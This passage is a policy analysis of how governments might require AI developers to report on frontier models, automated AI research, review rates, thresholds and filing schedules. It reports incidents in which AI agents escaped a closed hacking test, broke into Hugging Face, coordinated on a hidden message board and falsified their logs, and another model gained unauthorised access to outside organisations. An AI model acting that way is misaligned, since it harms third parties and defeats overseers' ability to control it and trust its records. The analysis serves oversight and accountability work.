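In August, the monitoring body learns almost nothing about what the model will be able to do, because the only test scores are from its predecessor. But it learns that a large run is about to start, and the number of chips and days agrees with the planned total. If releases usually follow training by several months, it can expect to need testers in the first half of the next year. It should ask a follow-up question about the cost claim, because a cheaper method would let other companies build similar models sooner.

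The June version gives officials much more information. At the lower token budget, the hacking score has risen by 15 percentage points, which looks like ordinary progress. At the higher budget, it has risen by 32 points and is still climbing, so a well-funded attacker would gain far more from the new model than the first figure suggests. Officials can also compare two fields and see that the model has become much more useful to a hostile state, while the company's security is still designed to stop only criminals. They can ask for tests with several agents before the October run begins, and they have a specific event from May to investigate.

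They also learn in June that 900 researchers have been using the model since February. The filing dates cause that delay, and better fields in the report would not have shortened it.

### Exact fields and open questions

Most of the specimen consists of exact fields, which need a number or a short factual answer. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that reporting requirements should probably be quite specific, because the relevant kinds of information are fairly clear and companies already publish model cards. Exact fields suit quantities such as training compute and token budgets, which can be compared between companies only if everyone counts them in the same way. An official can also see at once that a company has left a field empty, but may never notice that a long essay has avoided a subject.

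Whoever writes a reporting form has to choose its fields in advance and may leave out things that matter later. Mulani and Whittlestone chose their fields carefully in 2023, but their template has no place for token budgets, the security of the weights or internal deployment, all of which a monitoring body would want in 2026. A company could also have completed every field truthfully in July 2026 without mentioning that its agents had set up an unsanctioned message board.

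An open question can catch such things. The fourth topic in the Commerce proposal was one, and the EU code requires companies to describe developments that materially change the risks, such as a new way of improving models or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. But a company has to decide what is important enough to mention, and it may decide in its own favour. Penalising it for leaving something out would be hard, since it could usually argue that the matter seemed minor at the time. Officials would also find it hard to compare written answers from different companies.

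A report should consist of a short set of exact fields followed by one open question, and the monitoring body should have the right to ask for more. It can use the open answers to improve the form. For example, if two companies mention in the same year that their agents have started to communicate in unexpected ways, it can add a field on the subject for everyone. It should be slower to remove or redefine fields, because doing so breaks the record of how models have developed.

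The form can stay short if companies keep the supporting detail themselves. The EU code requires signatories to keep full descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards, which the AI Office can request. They must keep these for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, so if officials suspect in 2031 that a test from 2026 was flawed, they can still find out how the company ran it.

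## What a report on the automation of AI research should contain

Officials learned from the specimen report that 900 researchers were using an unreleased model and that its agents could start experiments without approval. They could not learn how much of the company's research the agents were doing, whether the agents were speeding it up, or how much of the agents' work anyone checked. In 2026 two American organisations proposed ways to obtain this missing information. The two organisations want many of the same details but disagree about whether the law should require companies to report them.

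### Why the subject gets a report of its own

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal AI law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would require developers to publish safety frameworks covering five areas of risk, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers would also have to file regular disclosures on only one of the five, automated AI research. ARI gives three reasons for treating it separately.

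Automating AI research could speed up advances in all other areas of AI, while rules only work if government can revise them about as fast as the technology changes. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), cites evidence that the length of the software tasks AI models can complete doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate it grows 3.3-fold in a year, but if automated research halved the doubling time, it would grow almost 11-fold. Within a year, a rule written for models that can do one day's work would then apply to models that can do almost eleven days' work instead of about three.

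ARI also argues that human oversight shrinks as automation grows, so government should set up reporting while people still follow the work closely. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes how competition could reduce oversight by pushing companies to hand most of their software research to agents. Accidents, misuse and misaligned behaviour would then be harder to spot, and agents might sabotage safety work.

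ARI's remaining reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. Researchers disagree about whether the process would cause runaway acceleration or stall. The evidence that could settle the disagreement comes from models that companies use internally and have reasons to keep private.

The first argument depends on automation speeding up progress, which is uncertain. IFP found good evidence that companies are automating more of their research, but much less evidence about the effects. In August 2026, Anthropic's own tests suggested that capabilities had started to grow faster, while independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent change in the rate. The evaluator METR has since estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. IFP also notes that full automation might only keep progress on its current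 trend, for instance if companies run short of data.

The argument about oversight holds even if automation doesn't speed up AI research. A company could automate most of its research, progress at the same speed as before, and still lose track of what its systems were doing.

### What the quarterly filing would contain

Under ARI's plan, each large frontier developer would send the federal government a confidential filing every quarter, and another within days of a material change. ARI adapted these filings from the reports that American securities law requires of listed companies. Congress would write four broad categories of research work into the statute, and a regulator would decide the subcategories and the measurement rules. ARI names only one of the four, "safety, evaluation, and oversight", so the law's drafters would have to work out the other three.

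The main figure in each category is the share of computing power used for autonomous work. ARI wants the filing to rest on measures that examiners can audit, and they can audit computing power because a company's clusters record which jobs ran on which chips and for how long.

Companies could add their own estimates, such as researcher-equivalent hours, meaning the time people would have needed for the same work. ARI would accept these only as supplements. Researcher-equivalent hours can't be checked against records, because no person did the work. If agents complete 1,000 tasks, a company can report 3,000 hours by assuming that each would have taken a person three hours, or 1,500 by assuming an hour and a half.

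The compute share is a firmer measure, but the regulator would have to define it carefully. Suppose a company uses 5 percent of its research compute to run agents, and those agents design and launch experiments that use another 60 percent. People launch the experiments that use the rest. The share is 5 percent if the company counts only the agents themselves, and 65 percent if it also counts the experiments they started. Both figures are useful, because the first shows how much compute the agents need and the second shows how much of the company's research they direct.

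Each filing would also describe how people review the agents' work. ARI would have companies measure this against a test of meaningful human oversight, with conditions that include whether:

- people can intervene, and do, before an agent's output enters the wider research work
- the number and speed of outputs still allow a supervisor to assess each distinct action properly
- the supervisor has enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe
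- the review procedures give people real control over decisions that the system makes by itself

The first condition is well drafted, since a company could not meet it merely by having a stop button that nobody uses. The second is very strict. A team whose agents produce tens of thousands of outputs a quarter could hardly assess each one, so a company would be tempted to define a "distinct action" as something large, such as a whole project. The other two require judgement, and most companies will judge themselves favourably. ARI therefore pairs the conditions with review-sampling rates, such as the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined.

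A company would face penalties for knowingly false statements and for failing to keep the required records, but not for a truthful disclosure alone or for an honest error that it found and corrected. That protection matters here because a company's admission that its staff can no longer keep up with its agents would be both the most worrying filing and one of the most useful.

### The Institute for Progress's five categories

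IFP starts from a wider question, which is what policymakers and the public would need to know to understand automated AI research at all. It lists five categories of information:

1. General AI capabilities and the science of AI, such as how well internal models handle long or messy tasks, and how much each part of training contributes to progress.
2. Capabilities relevant to AI research, such as writing code, choosing and running experiments, and managing a research team's work.
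3. Each company's own automation, including changes in staff numbers and AI use, the tasks it delegates, how often people review them, and the computing power used by AI-designed and human-designed experiments.
4. How each company manages the risks of automation, and any incidents that result.
5. Model behaviour specifications, like those that the EU code requires.

ARI's filing mostly covers IFP's third category and part of its fourth. The first two categories would help officials interpret the filing. If a company reported that agents had doubled their share of its research, officials could use the second category to judge whether the agents had become more capable or the company had become more willing to delegate.

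IFP says it built on findings from the Elasticity Institute and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET held a workshop on the subject and published the results in January 2026 as *When AI Builds AI*. It concluded that existing evidence, including benchmarks, was not good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Outsiders depended almost entirely on what CSET called "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", and the first laws on frontier AI did not focus on indicators of automation. CSET recommended collecting existing indicators more systematically and developing new ones. It said governments had a range of policy options and did not settle on one.

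*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which proposes 14 measures that companies could track, takes a similar view of benchmarks. Models soon score so highly on a test that it can no longer distinguish between them. Even a good test measures what a model could do, and a company may delegate much less or much more than that. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026), reports that the problem is getting worse and that AI R&D capabilities are becoming harder to measure. IFP's third category, which covers what companies actually delegate, is therefore more important than its place in the list might suggest.

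### What OpenAI already measures

Companies can already produce many of these figures. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices the company charges its customers. Researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. The agents worked the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person. Before June, they had worked less in total than the people did.

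OpenAI also sorted the agents' work into Epoch AI's six phases of AI research, which run from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. The agents' work grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small part of it. This breakdown is valuable because it helps distinguish a company whose agents write code from one whose agents decide what to study next.

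OpenAI had an AI system classify the outcomes of the agents' tasks and estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours, so the agents often hadn't succeeded on their own.

A second OpenAI study, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimated that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. The median researcher was now using $2,400 of AI a day, and the heaviest users spent up to $23,000. Success varied greatly with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed in 75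 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

Because of this variation, one overall success rate could mislead officials. If a company's agents did equal numbers of the two types of task, they would succeed 52 percent of the time. If the company then gave them four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the overall rate would rise to 68 percent, although the agents had not improved at either. A report should therefore give the success rate and the number of tasks for each type and length of task.

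### What each measure shows

A monitoring body wants to know how much of the research AI is doing, whether progress is speeding up, and whether people are losing oversight. The table lists the question each measure mainly helps to answer, and how a company could change the number without changing anything else.

| Measure | What it mainly tracks | How a company could change the number alone |
|---|---|---|
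| Share of compute used for autonomous work | Automation | Have a person click "approve" and stop calling the work autonomous |
| Researcher-equivalent hours | Automation | Assume that people would have worked faster |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | Automation | Count more of its staff as researchers |
| AI spending per researcher | Automation | Change the list price of its own models |
| Task success rate | Automation that is possible | Leave out more tasks as uncertain |
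| Human interventions per task | Automation and oversight, mixed together | Count a string of corrections as one |
| Experiments per researcher | Speed of activity | Split one experiment into several |
| Lines of code changed | Speed of activity | Accept longer code for the same job |
| Gain in capability each quarter | Speed of progress | Train on material that resembles the tests |
| Share of outputs that people review | Oversight | Count a glance as a review |

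Some of these changes could happen innocently. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, but another company might reasonably count only scientists. OpenAI also leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. This is sensible, but if those tasks are mostly failures, the reported success rate will be too high. To interpret the rate, officials would need to know how many tasks the company excluded.

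AI spending is an imperfect measure of AI use because it also depends on the prices OpenAI sets. Median spending rose from $600 to $2,400 in a few months, which almost certainly reflects much heavier use. But if OpenAI had halved its prices in that time, the same use would have come to $1,200. Spending would also rise if researchers switched to a more expensive model, even if they did nothing new with it. A report could avoid this by valuing all use at one fixed set of prices, or by also giving the amount of computing used.

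The newsletter Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that the 3.1 figure measures how long agents run and doesn't count discoveries or successful experiments. An agent that spends eight hours stuck on a bug adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours finding a better way to train models. The figure therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's research is going three or four times as fast.

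Even when agents really do speed up individual tasks, the whole research process speeds up by less. OpenAI expects the work that agents do worst to take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. Suppose agents make 80 percent of the work on a project ten times faster and leave the rest unchanged. The project then takes 28 percent as long, which makes it about 3.6 times as fast. If the agents did their part instantly, the project would still be only five times as fast.

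Only one of the ten measures, the gain in capability, directly tracks the speed of progress, and it does not show the cause. A company's models might improve faster because agents are doing more of the research, or because the company bought more chips. OpenAI found that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but noted that its computing power had also grown a great deal. A monitoring body would need to compare capability, automation and total computing power over several quarters to tell the two explanations apart.

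Interventions are the hardest to interpret. If people step in half as often as they did last quarter, the agents may be making fewer mistakes or the supervisors may be noticing fewer of them. A company could find out by having experienced staff recheck a random sample of finished work each quarter. If they also find half as many mistakes, the agents have probably improved. If they find as many as before or more, supervision has probably weakened.

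OpenAI's experience last summer also shows that measures must cover the whole company. On 7 August it restricted work on its Astra model after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59.2 percent, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that the total dropped by only about 2 percent. An official who saw a report on Astra alone would have thought that this kind of training had more than halved, when most of the computing power taken from Astra-class models had moved to other models.

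### Why a report needs both rates and volumes

The share of outputs that people review is the most direct measure of oversight, but it can mislead without the total number of outputs. Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 outputs in one quarter, such as pieces of code and experimental results, and people review 10 percent of them. In the next quarter the agents produce 40,000 and people review 4 percent. The share has fallen by more than half, although the number of outputs reviewed has risen from 1,000 to 1,600.

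| | First quarter | Second quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 10,000 | 40,000 | 4 times as many |
| Share reviewed | 10% | 4% | Down by 6 percentage points |
| Reviewed | 1,000 | 1,600 | Up by 60% |
| Not reviewed | 9,000 | 38,400 | 4.3 times as many |

The company could truthfully announce that its staff had reviewed 60 percent more outputs from its agents than in the first quarter, even though the share reviewed had fallen by 60 percent. The increase in unreviewed outputs matters most for safety, and neither percentage shows that 29,400 more of them went into the company's research. If one output in every 1,000 has a serious flaw, and reviewers catch every flaw in the outputs they read, about 9 flaws got through in the first quarter and about 38 in the second.

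A steady review rate can hide the same problem. If the agents produced 100,000 outputs in the third quarter and people again reviewed 10 percent, the rate would be back where it started, but 90,000 outputs would have gone unreviewed. The number of unreviewed outputs isn't enough by itself either. Another company might also leave 38,400 outputs unreviewed, but out of 384,000. It would be reviewing 90 percent of its agents' work, and its main problem would be finding enough reviewers.

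The report should also state how many hours reviewers spent on reviews. If the staff in the example spent 500 hours in each quarter, they had 30 minutes per item in the first quarter and under 19 in the second. ARI's second condition is meant to detect this kind of pressure, which can't be seen from the rate or the volume.

Reviewing 4 percent might still be adequate, depending on what the outputs were and how the company chose which to review. Most of the 40,000 could be routine summaries of test results. If 800 were changes to the software that monitors the agents, and people reviewed all 800, oversight of the riskiest work could have improved even as the overall rate fell. But if the company let its agents choose what people saw, even a much higher rate would offer little reassurance. The report should give separate counts of outputs and reviews for high-stakes work, and explain how the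 company selects outputs for review.

A company could also change the rate by redefining an output. If it bundled the 40,000 outputs into 10,000 packages of four, and its staff opened 1,600 packages but read only one item in each, it could report a review rate of 16 percent for the same amount of reading. The regulator would have to define an output in advance, perhaps as the smallest change a company's systems record separately, and companies would have to use that definition every quarter.

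### Which figures the law should require

ARI concludes that disclosure must be mandatory and uniform, because companies have reasons to keep the evidence private. IFP wants companies to publish the information in its first three categories, but does "not recommend legal mandates to disclose this information". It would limit legal duties to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and model behaviour specifications. IFP notes that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident in which its agents hacked Hugging Face. It thinks bills already before Congress would fill most of these gaps, though requiring companies to disclose behaviour specifications would take new legislation.

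IFP prefers voluntary publication partly because it wants to revive an older habit of openness. OpenAI published detailed information about its GPT-3 model in 2020, and Google did the same in 2022 for its research on how performance depends on computing power and data. IFP wants employees and industry bodies to press companies to publish such details again. It believes that the leading American and Chinese companies already understand most of the industry-wide technical measures, so publishing them would reveal little. IFP also says that any policy adopted now should impose little burden if automated research proves less important than expected, and should not create a regulatory apparatus open to misuse. Compulsory filing is harder to justify by those tests than voluntary publication.

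The measures also support IFP's position. OpenAI describes its own methods as preliminary, and a law that fixed them now might make companies report agent-workdays long after the figure had stopped being useful. Publication also lets outsiders correct mistakes. Popular AI could explain what the 3.1 figure meant because OpenAI had published it, whereas ARI's plan would give the public only summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight, and a yearly report combining the companies' figures.

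But a monitoring body could not rely on figures that a company can stop publishing at any time. CSET had already found that voluntary releases were patchy, and IFP built on that work. IFP argues that the public interest in each company's automation outweighs commercial sensitivity. If so, it is hard to see why the company should decide whether to disclose it. ARI's proposal also addresses some of the concern about fixing bad measures in law, since the regulator could revise the measurement rules without going back to Congress.

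OpenAI says that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. This goes further than ARI's proposal, which would keep most filings confidential, and IFP's, which would make research metrics voluntary. OpenAI already collects such figures, so a mandate might burden it less than its rivals, but its support still makes it harder to argue that a reporting duty would be impractical.

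The two proposals can also be combined if the law requires only figures companies can take from their own records. These would be the compute used by agents and by the experiments they start, the number of outputs and reviews, and the hours people spend reviewing, each broken down by type of work. Companies would send these figures to the monitoring body in confidence. Success rates and estimates of human time depend on methods that are still changing, so for now companies could publish those voluntarily, with enough detail for other researchers to find errors. A regulator could make a measure compulsory once several companies calculated it the same way.

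## Who should report, and when

The reports described above suit a handful of companies, but not the thousands of firms and laboratories that train small models, so a law needs a threshold. Legislators have based thresholds on the computing power used to train a model, the developer's spending, its revenue, and what its models can do. Many thresholds combine two of these. ARI, for example, would cover a company that has started a training run of at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

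Which companies should report is still an open question. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California should carry out SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) count this choice among the decisions that will shape the state's approach for years.

### What each threshold measures

A company can work out early from its training compute whether it must report, but compute is only a rough guide to capability, and it is becoming less reliable. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. That month, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that relied on a threshold of 10^26 operations. Much of o1's improvement came from new training methods and from extra computing while it answered a question, which a training threshold doesn't count. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier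 models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also list questions about which operations to count. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations in its final training run, 2 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data, and 2 × 10^25 on training that failed and had to be repeated. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 if everything counts and 7 × 10^25 if only the final run does. Two states with the same threshold between these totals could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a company near the threshold would prefer the lower count.

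A fixed compute threshold will also cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. With the chips assumed in the specimen report, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million, and if the price halved twice it would cost $35 million. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047 predicted that the bill might come to cover routine work while missing efficient smaller models. The later SB 53 allows for revision by letting the California Department of Technology recommend new definitions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. ARI wants a regulator to review the threshold on a fixed cycle.

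Revenue is easy to check, but spending on training is a better guide to what a company could build. The law would have to define that spending, because some companies rent chips by the hour and others bought theirs years earlier.

A capability threshold most directly measures the abilities governments worry about, but a company can apply it only once it has a model to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that researchers still disagree about how to measure dangerous abilities, and that these are hardest to assess during training, when they are likely to emerge.

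### Three difficult cases

Three hypothetical developers show how much the choice matters. The first is a start-up that spends $40 million to train one model with 3 × 10^25 operations. The model matches the previous year's best, which took ten times as many operations. That reduction is plausible, since Barnett's range for a year's improvement in methods is 3-fold to 60-fold. The second is a company with $20 billion in revenue that spends $1 billion a year on twenty models of about 4 × 10^25 operations each. The third is a laboratory with 100 chips at a university that has a hospital and a total income of $5 billion.

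| Threshold | Start-up with a cheaper model | Rich company with many medium models | University laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model above 10^26 operations | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| One model above 10^25 operations | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| $100 million a year spent on training | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| $500 million in revenue | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
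| Both 10^26 operations and $100 million | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Dangerous capability | Covered once tested | Depends on the models | Covered only for an unusual model |

If the previous year's best model came from a company that reports, officials already know roughly what the start-up's model can do, so leaving the start-up out is less serious than it looks. But they don't know that someone can now build a model like it for $40 million. This gap matters most if the start-up publishes the weights, because anyone could then use the model without the safeguards that the larger company put around its own.

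A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover the start-up, but at the same assumed price a run of that size costs only $14 million, which many companies will soon be able to afford. The EU uses this threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine approaches to regulating frontier AI, notes that the EU can also designate smaller models directly if they pose a systemic risk. A regulator with this power can cover an exceptional start-up without covering ordinary ones.

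Joint thresholds on computing and revenue can miss a rich company that spreads its computing over several models. Under SB 53, a company that uses about 8 × 10^26 operations a year isn't a frontier developer, whatever its revenue, if no single model passes 10^26. This could matter because developers increasingly combine several models with other software, and the combination may be able to do things that none of the models can do alone.

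The university falls far below most thresholds, since its 100 chips would need about 79 years to complete 10^26 operations. A test of revenue alone would wrongly include it, because the hospital's income has nothing to do with AI. Biology is the harder case, because the laboratory could reach the lower threshold that President Biden's order set for biological models, 10^23 operations, in 29 days. There is a reasonable case for asking the university to send a short notice, since even a small biological model could be dangerous, but none for requiring quarterly filings on its researchers' use of agents.

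### The company or the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models. They suggest a threshold based on a company's total annual spending on AI research or computing, and they estimate that five to ten American companies are building frontier systems.

Reporting duties work better when they attach to companies rather than to individual models. Much of what a monitoring body needs to know is about the company, such as when it will start its next large training run, who could steal its model weights, and how much of its AI agents' work people review. If the duty attached to individual models, a company could keep each training run just below the reporting threshold and report none of this.

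The main objection to a threshold based on company spending is that it covers a large firm's trivial models and misses a small firm with a breakthrough. The reporting form can be limited to each company's most capable models, and the government can designate the small firm as one that must report. Milestone reports still have to be tied to particular models, because milestones such as the start of training or sale apply to a model rather than a company.

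A company should have to report if it spends more than a set amount on training each year, perhaps ARI's $100 million, or if it plans a single training run above the compute threshold. At present prices, the two tests would cover nearly the same companies, but a company that trains many medium-sized models would meet only the spending test. It would still have to report because either test is enough, whereas ARI and California each require two together.

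### Data-centre operators

A company that rents out chips knows who is using them and roughly how many they use, so it is well placed to be a second source of information, alongside developers. SB 1047 would have placed duties on computing providers as well as developers, according to CSIS. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government ensure that these companies verify who their customers are, as banks must.

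Operators should report, but their reports should be short. An operator can say that a customer has rented 50,000 chips for three months. It usually can't say what the customer is training, and it shouldn't read the customer's data to find out. These reports would mainly help officials discover developers they didn't know about. They would work poorly for the start-up above, which could split its training run of about 21 million chip-hours (roughly 10,000 chips for 12 weeks) among several operators. Where a developer owns its data centres, a separate operator's report would add little.

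### The burden on small developers

Paperwork costs a small company proportionally more than a large one. The Commerce Department estimated that its abandoned survey would take each company about 333 hours a year, or about $67,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. That is about 0.07 percent of training spending for a company that spends $100 million, but more than 3 percent for one that spends $2 million. A start-up might also have no lawyer, so its engineers would have to write the report.

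Every serious proposal exempts the start-up from filing. This exemption is a good argument for a spending threshold, because a small company can see from its accounts that it is exempt. Under a compute threshold, a growing company might need expert advice on whether to count its artificial data.

Exempting companies below the reporting threshold doesn't help one that has just crossed it, which may have a tenth of the staff of its largest rivals. California eases the change by exempting smaller frontier developers from some duties, such as publishing a safety framework, though they must still publish a report on each new model, as Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* notes. A law could also give a newly covered company a few months before its first quarterly filing. It shouldn't delay incident reports, since a small company's model can do as much damage as a large one's.

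Duplication is a more serious complaint. CCIA, a technology trade association, compared SB 53 with an early version of New York's bill and found different deadlines and different definitions of serious harm (50 casualties in SB 53, 100 in the New York bill). Each extra law adds to a company's legal work, but officials learn little more about its models. A shared form and a shared deadline would solve this, but exempting small developers doesn't, because a medium-sized company covered by every law suffers most.

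### What each kind of report misses

Reports that arrive at the wrong time are useless, even if they come from the right companies. Each of the four types typically misses something particular.

| Type | Works well for | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic | Trends, comparisons between companies | Sudden changes between filing dates |
| Milestone | Preparing for a new model | Changes between milestones; models the company never releases, if release is the trigger |
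| Material-change | Sudden changes | Gradual change; anything the company considers minor |
| Incident | Learning from failures | Dangers that have not yet caused an incident |

Gradual change is easy to overlook if companies report only material changes. Suppose agents direct 20 percent of a company's research computing in January, and the share rises by 3 percentage points a month. No single month's rise looks material, so the company never sends a notice, even though the share reaches 56 percent after a year. Four quarterly reports would show the trend.

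Incident reports have a narrower use than their prominence suggests. They can explain a failure in great detail, but they don't provide baseline figures to compare it with. If officials learn that AI agents broke out of one test, they will want to know how many similar tests the company ran without trouble, which they can get from a periodic report.

### The pattern of US securities law

American securities law has combined these types for decades. After the crash of 1929, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to require public companies to disclose risks to their investors. A company files a full report each year on Form 10-K, a shorter one each quarter on Form 10-Q, and Form 8-K within four business days when something significant happens in between (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, 2025).

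Companies must always file an 8-K for some events, such as bankruptcy. They must report others only if they are material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider them important. Courts weigh both how likely an event is and how large its effects would be. Since 2023 companies have had to report material cybersecurity incidents on an 8-K and describe each year how they manage cyber risks. Strauss and colleagues think the rule has worked and that companies now disclose such incidents faster and in a more comparable form.

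ARI's proposed filings on the automation of AI research copy this pattern, including the four-business-day deadline. The prompt notice would give auditable figures on the material change and describe any response the change had triggered under the company's own safety framework.

The word "material" is a weak point in the analogy. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from 1,741 companies, covering November 2022 to September 2025. Almost all concerned business, such as licensing deals and computing contracts, and hardly any concerned risks, which is unsurprising for a form meant for investors. A break-in by a company's agents might cost it $1 million. If the company had $50 billion in revenue, an investor could reasonably ignore the break-in, but a government should not.

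An AI law should therefore rely mainly on automatic triggers. It might require a company to file a report whenever a model reaches a danger level defined in the company's own safety framework, the company first lets agents do a type of work without approval, or an agent gains access to a system outside its permitted environment. A general clause on material changes could cover whatever the list omits.

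Strauss and colleagues would put much less weight on fixed dates. They argue that regular reporting encourages companies to time decisions around the filing dates, and that it can delay important news until the next filing. An AI company might wait until 1 July to give its agents new powers so that they didn't appear in the June report. But it gains nothing by waiting if the change is on the automatic list. Fixed dates also make every company answer the same questions about the same months, which prompt notices can't do.

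### How old the information is

The earlier hypothetical case assumed that companies filed on the last day of each quarter, but in practice they need time to collect the figures. Suppose each report covers T months and arrives L months after the period ends. On the day it arrives, its newest information is L months old. Just before the next report arrives, that information is L + T months old. Its average age between reports is L + T/2 months.

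AI capabilities keep growing as reported information ages. If a measure of capability doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(A/D) by the time the information is A months old. If quarterly reports arrive a month after the quarter ends, the latest information is 2.5 months old on average and 4 months old at worst. With a doubling time of seven months, capability grows by a factor of 2^(2.5/7), or about 1.28, in 2.5 months.

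| Schedule | Average and worst age, in months | Growth if D = 7 | Growth if D = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, one week late | 0.75 and 1.25 | 1.08 and 1.13 | 1.16 and 1.28 |
| Quarterly, one month late | 2.5 and 4 | 1.28 and 1.49 | 1.64 and 2.21 |
| Every six months, one week late | 3.25 and 6.25 | 1.38 and 1.86 | 1.90 and 3.45 |
| Yearly, one month late | 7 and 13 | 2.0 and 3.6 | 4.0 and 13.1 |

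The right value of D is uncertain. The Institute for Progress cites a doubling time of seven months for the length of software tasks that models can complete. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. If seven months was right for that earlier period, D would now be about 3.5 months. If progress was already faster then, D would be even shorter. If D were two months, officials' figures would understate capability by a factor of 2.4 on average and 4 at worst, even on the quarterly schedule.

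Yearly reports are clearly too slow under any of these assumptions. Quarterly reports are tolerable at seven months and poor at 3.5. Under the formula, cutting a month from L reduces the average age by a full month, while cutting a month from T reduces it by only half a month. A regulator that wanted fresher information could start with the easier change, a shorter deadline for the same four reports a year, before asking companies to write twelve.

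These factors overstate the problem if growth is steady, because officials who know the trend can correct for the delay. An analyst who receives a figure 2.5 months old can multiply it by 1.28. The correction fails when the trend changes, for example because a new training method suddenly makes models much better at hacking. Reports on a fixed schedule are slow to reveal this kind of change, so even a quarterly cycle needs prompt notices alongside it.

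### The Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a hard case for all these rules because it was serious, but it happened inside a company's own test and nobody was physically hurt.

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be closed. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, in effect stealing the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found a hidden message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They also falsified parts of their activity logs.

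California's emergency services office did not consider the attack reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53. Nobody had been hurt, so it did not count as a loss of control under the law.

The law's rule on deception might have applied. It doesn't require an injury, but it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking, not deception, and the agents had falsified their logs. Someone would still have to show that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, considers it unclear whether any of the past year's incidents were reportable.

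California chose this narrow rule deliberately. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* reported in 2025 that the state's lawmakers had limited reports of hacking to cases of physical harm, while New York's bill at the time also covered potential harm. Later negotiations brought New York close to California's approach. OpenAI has since asked that California's law, SB 53, "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

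The EU learned of the breach because OpenAI told the AI Office. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the office found the documents OpenAI had volunteered insufficient and sent the company a formal request for information. The office did the same with Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

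Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that it did, but that companies may not have to report similar incidents in future. Constantin reports that other lawyers say the AI Act's research exemption excludes testing entirely.

The exemption covers research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Read literally, it includes an internal test of an unreleased model. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. These agents did reach the real world, but the Act uses that phrase for trials that a company plans, and OpenAI hadn't planned this one. The argument for an exemption is much weaker if a model involved was already on sale.

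The second doubt is whether the event is severe enough to count under the Act. In an article on high-risk systems, Taylor Wessing (2025) lists the Act's four types of serious incident: serious harm to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in at a company that hosts AI models might count as harm to property, or the company's servers might count as critical infrastructure, but neither is certain. The Code of Practice sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that fits the event much better, but the code is voluntary and can't widen the Act's scope.

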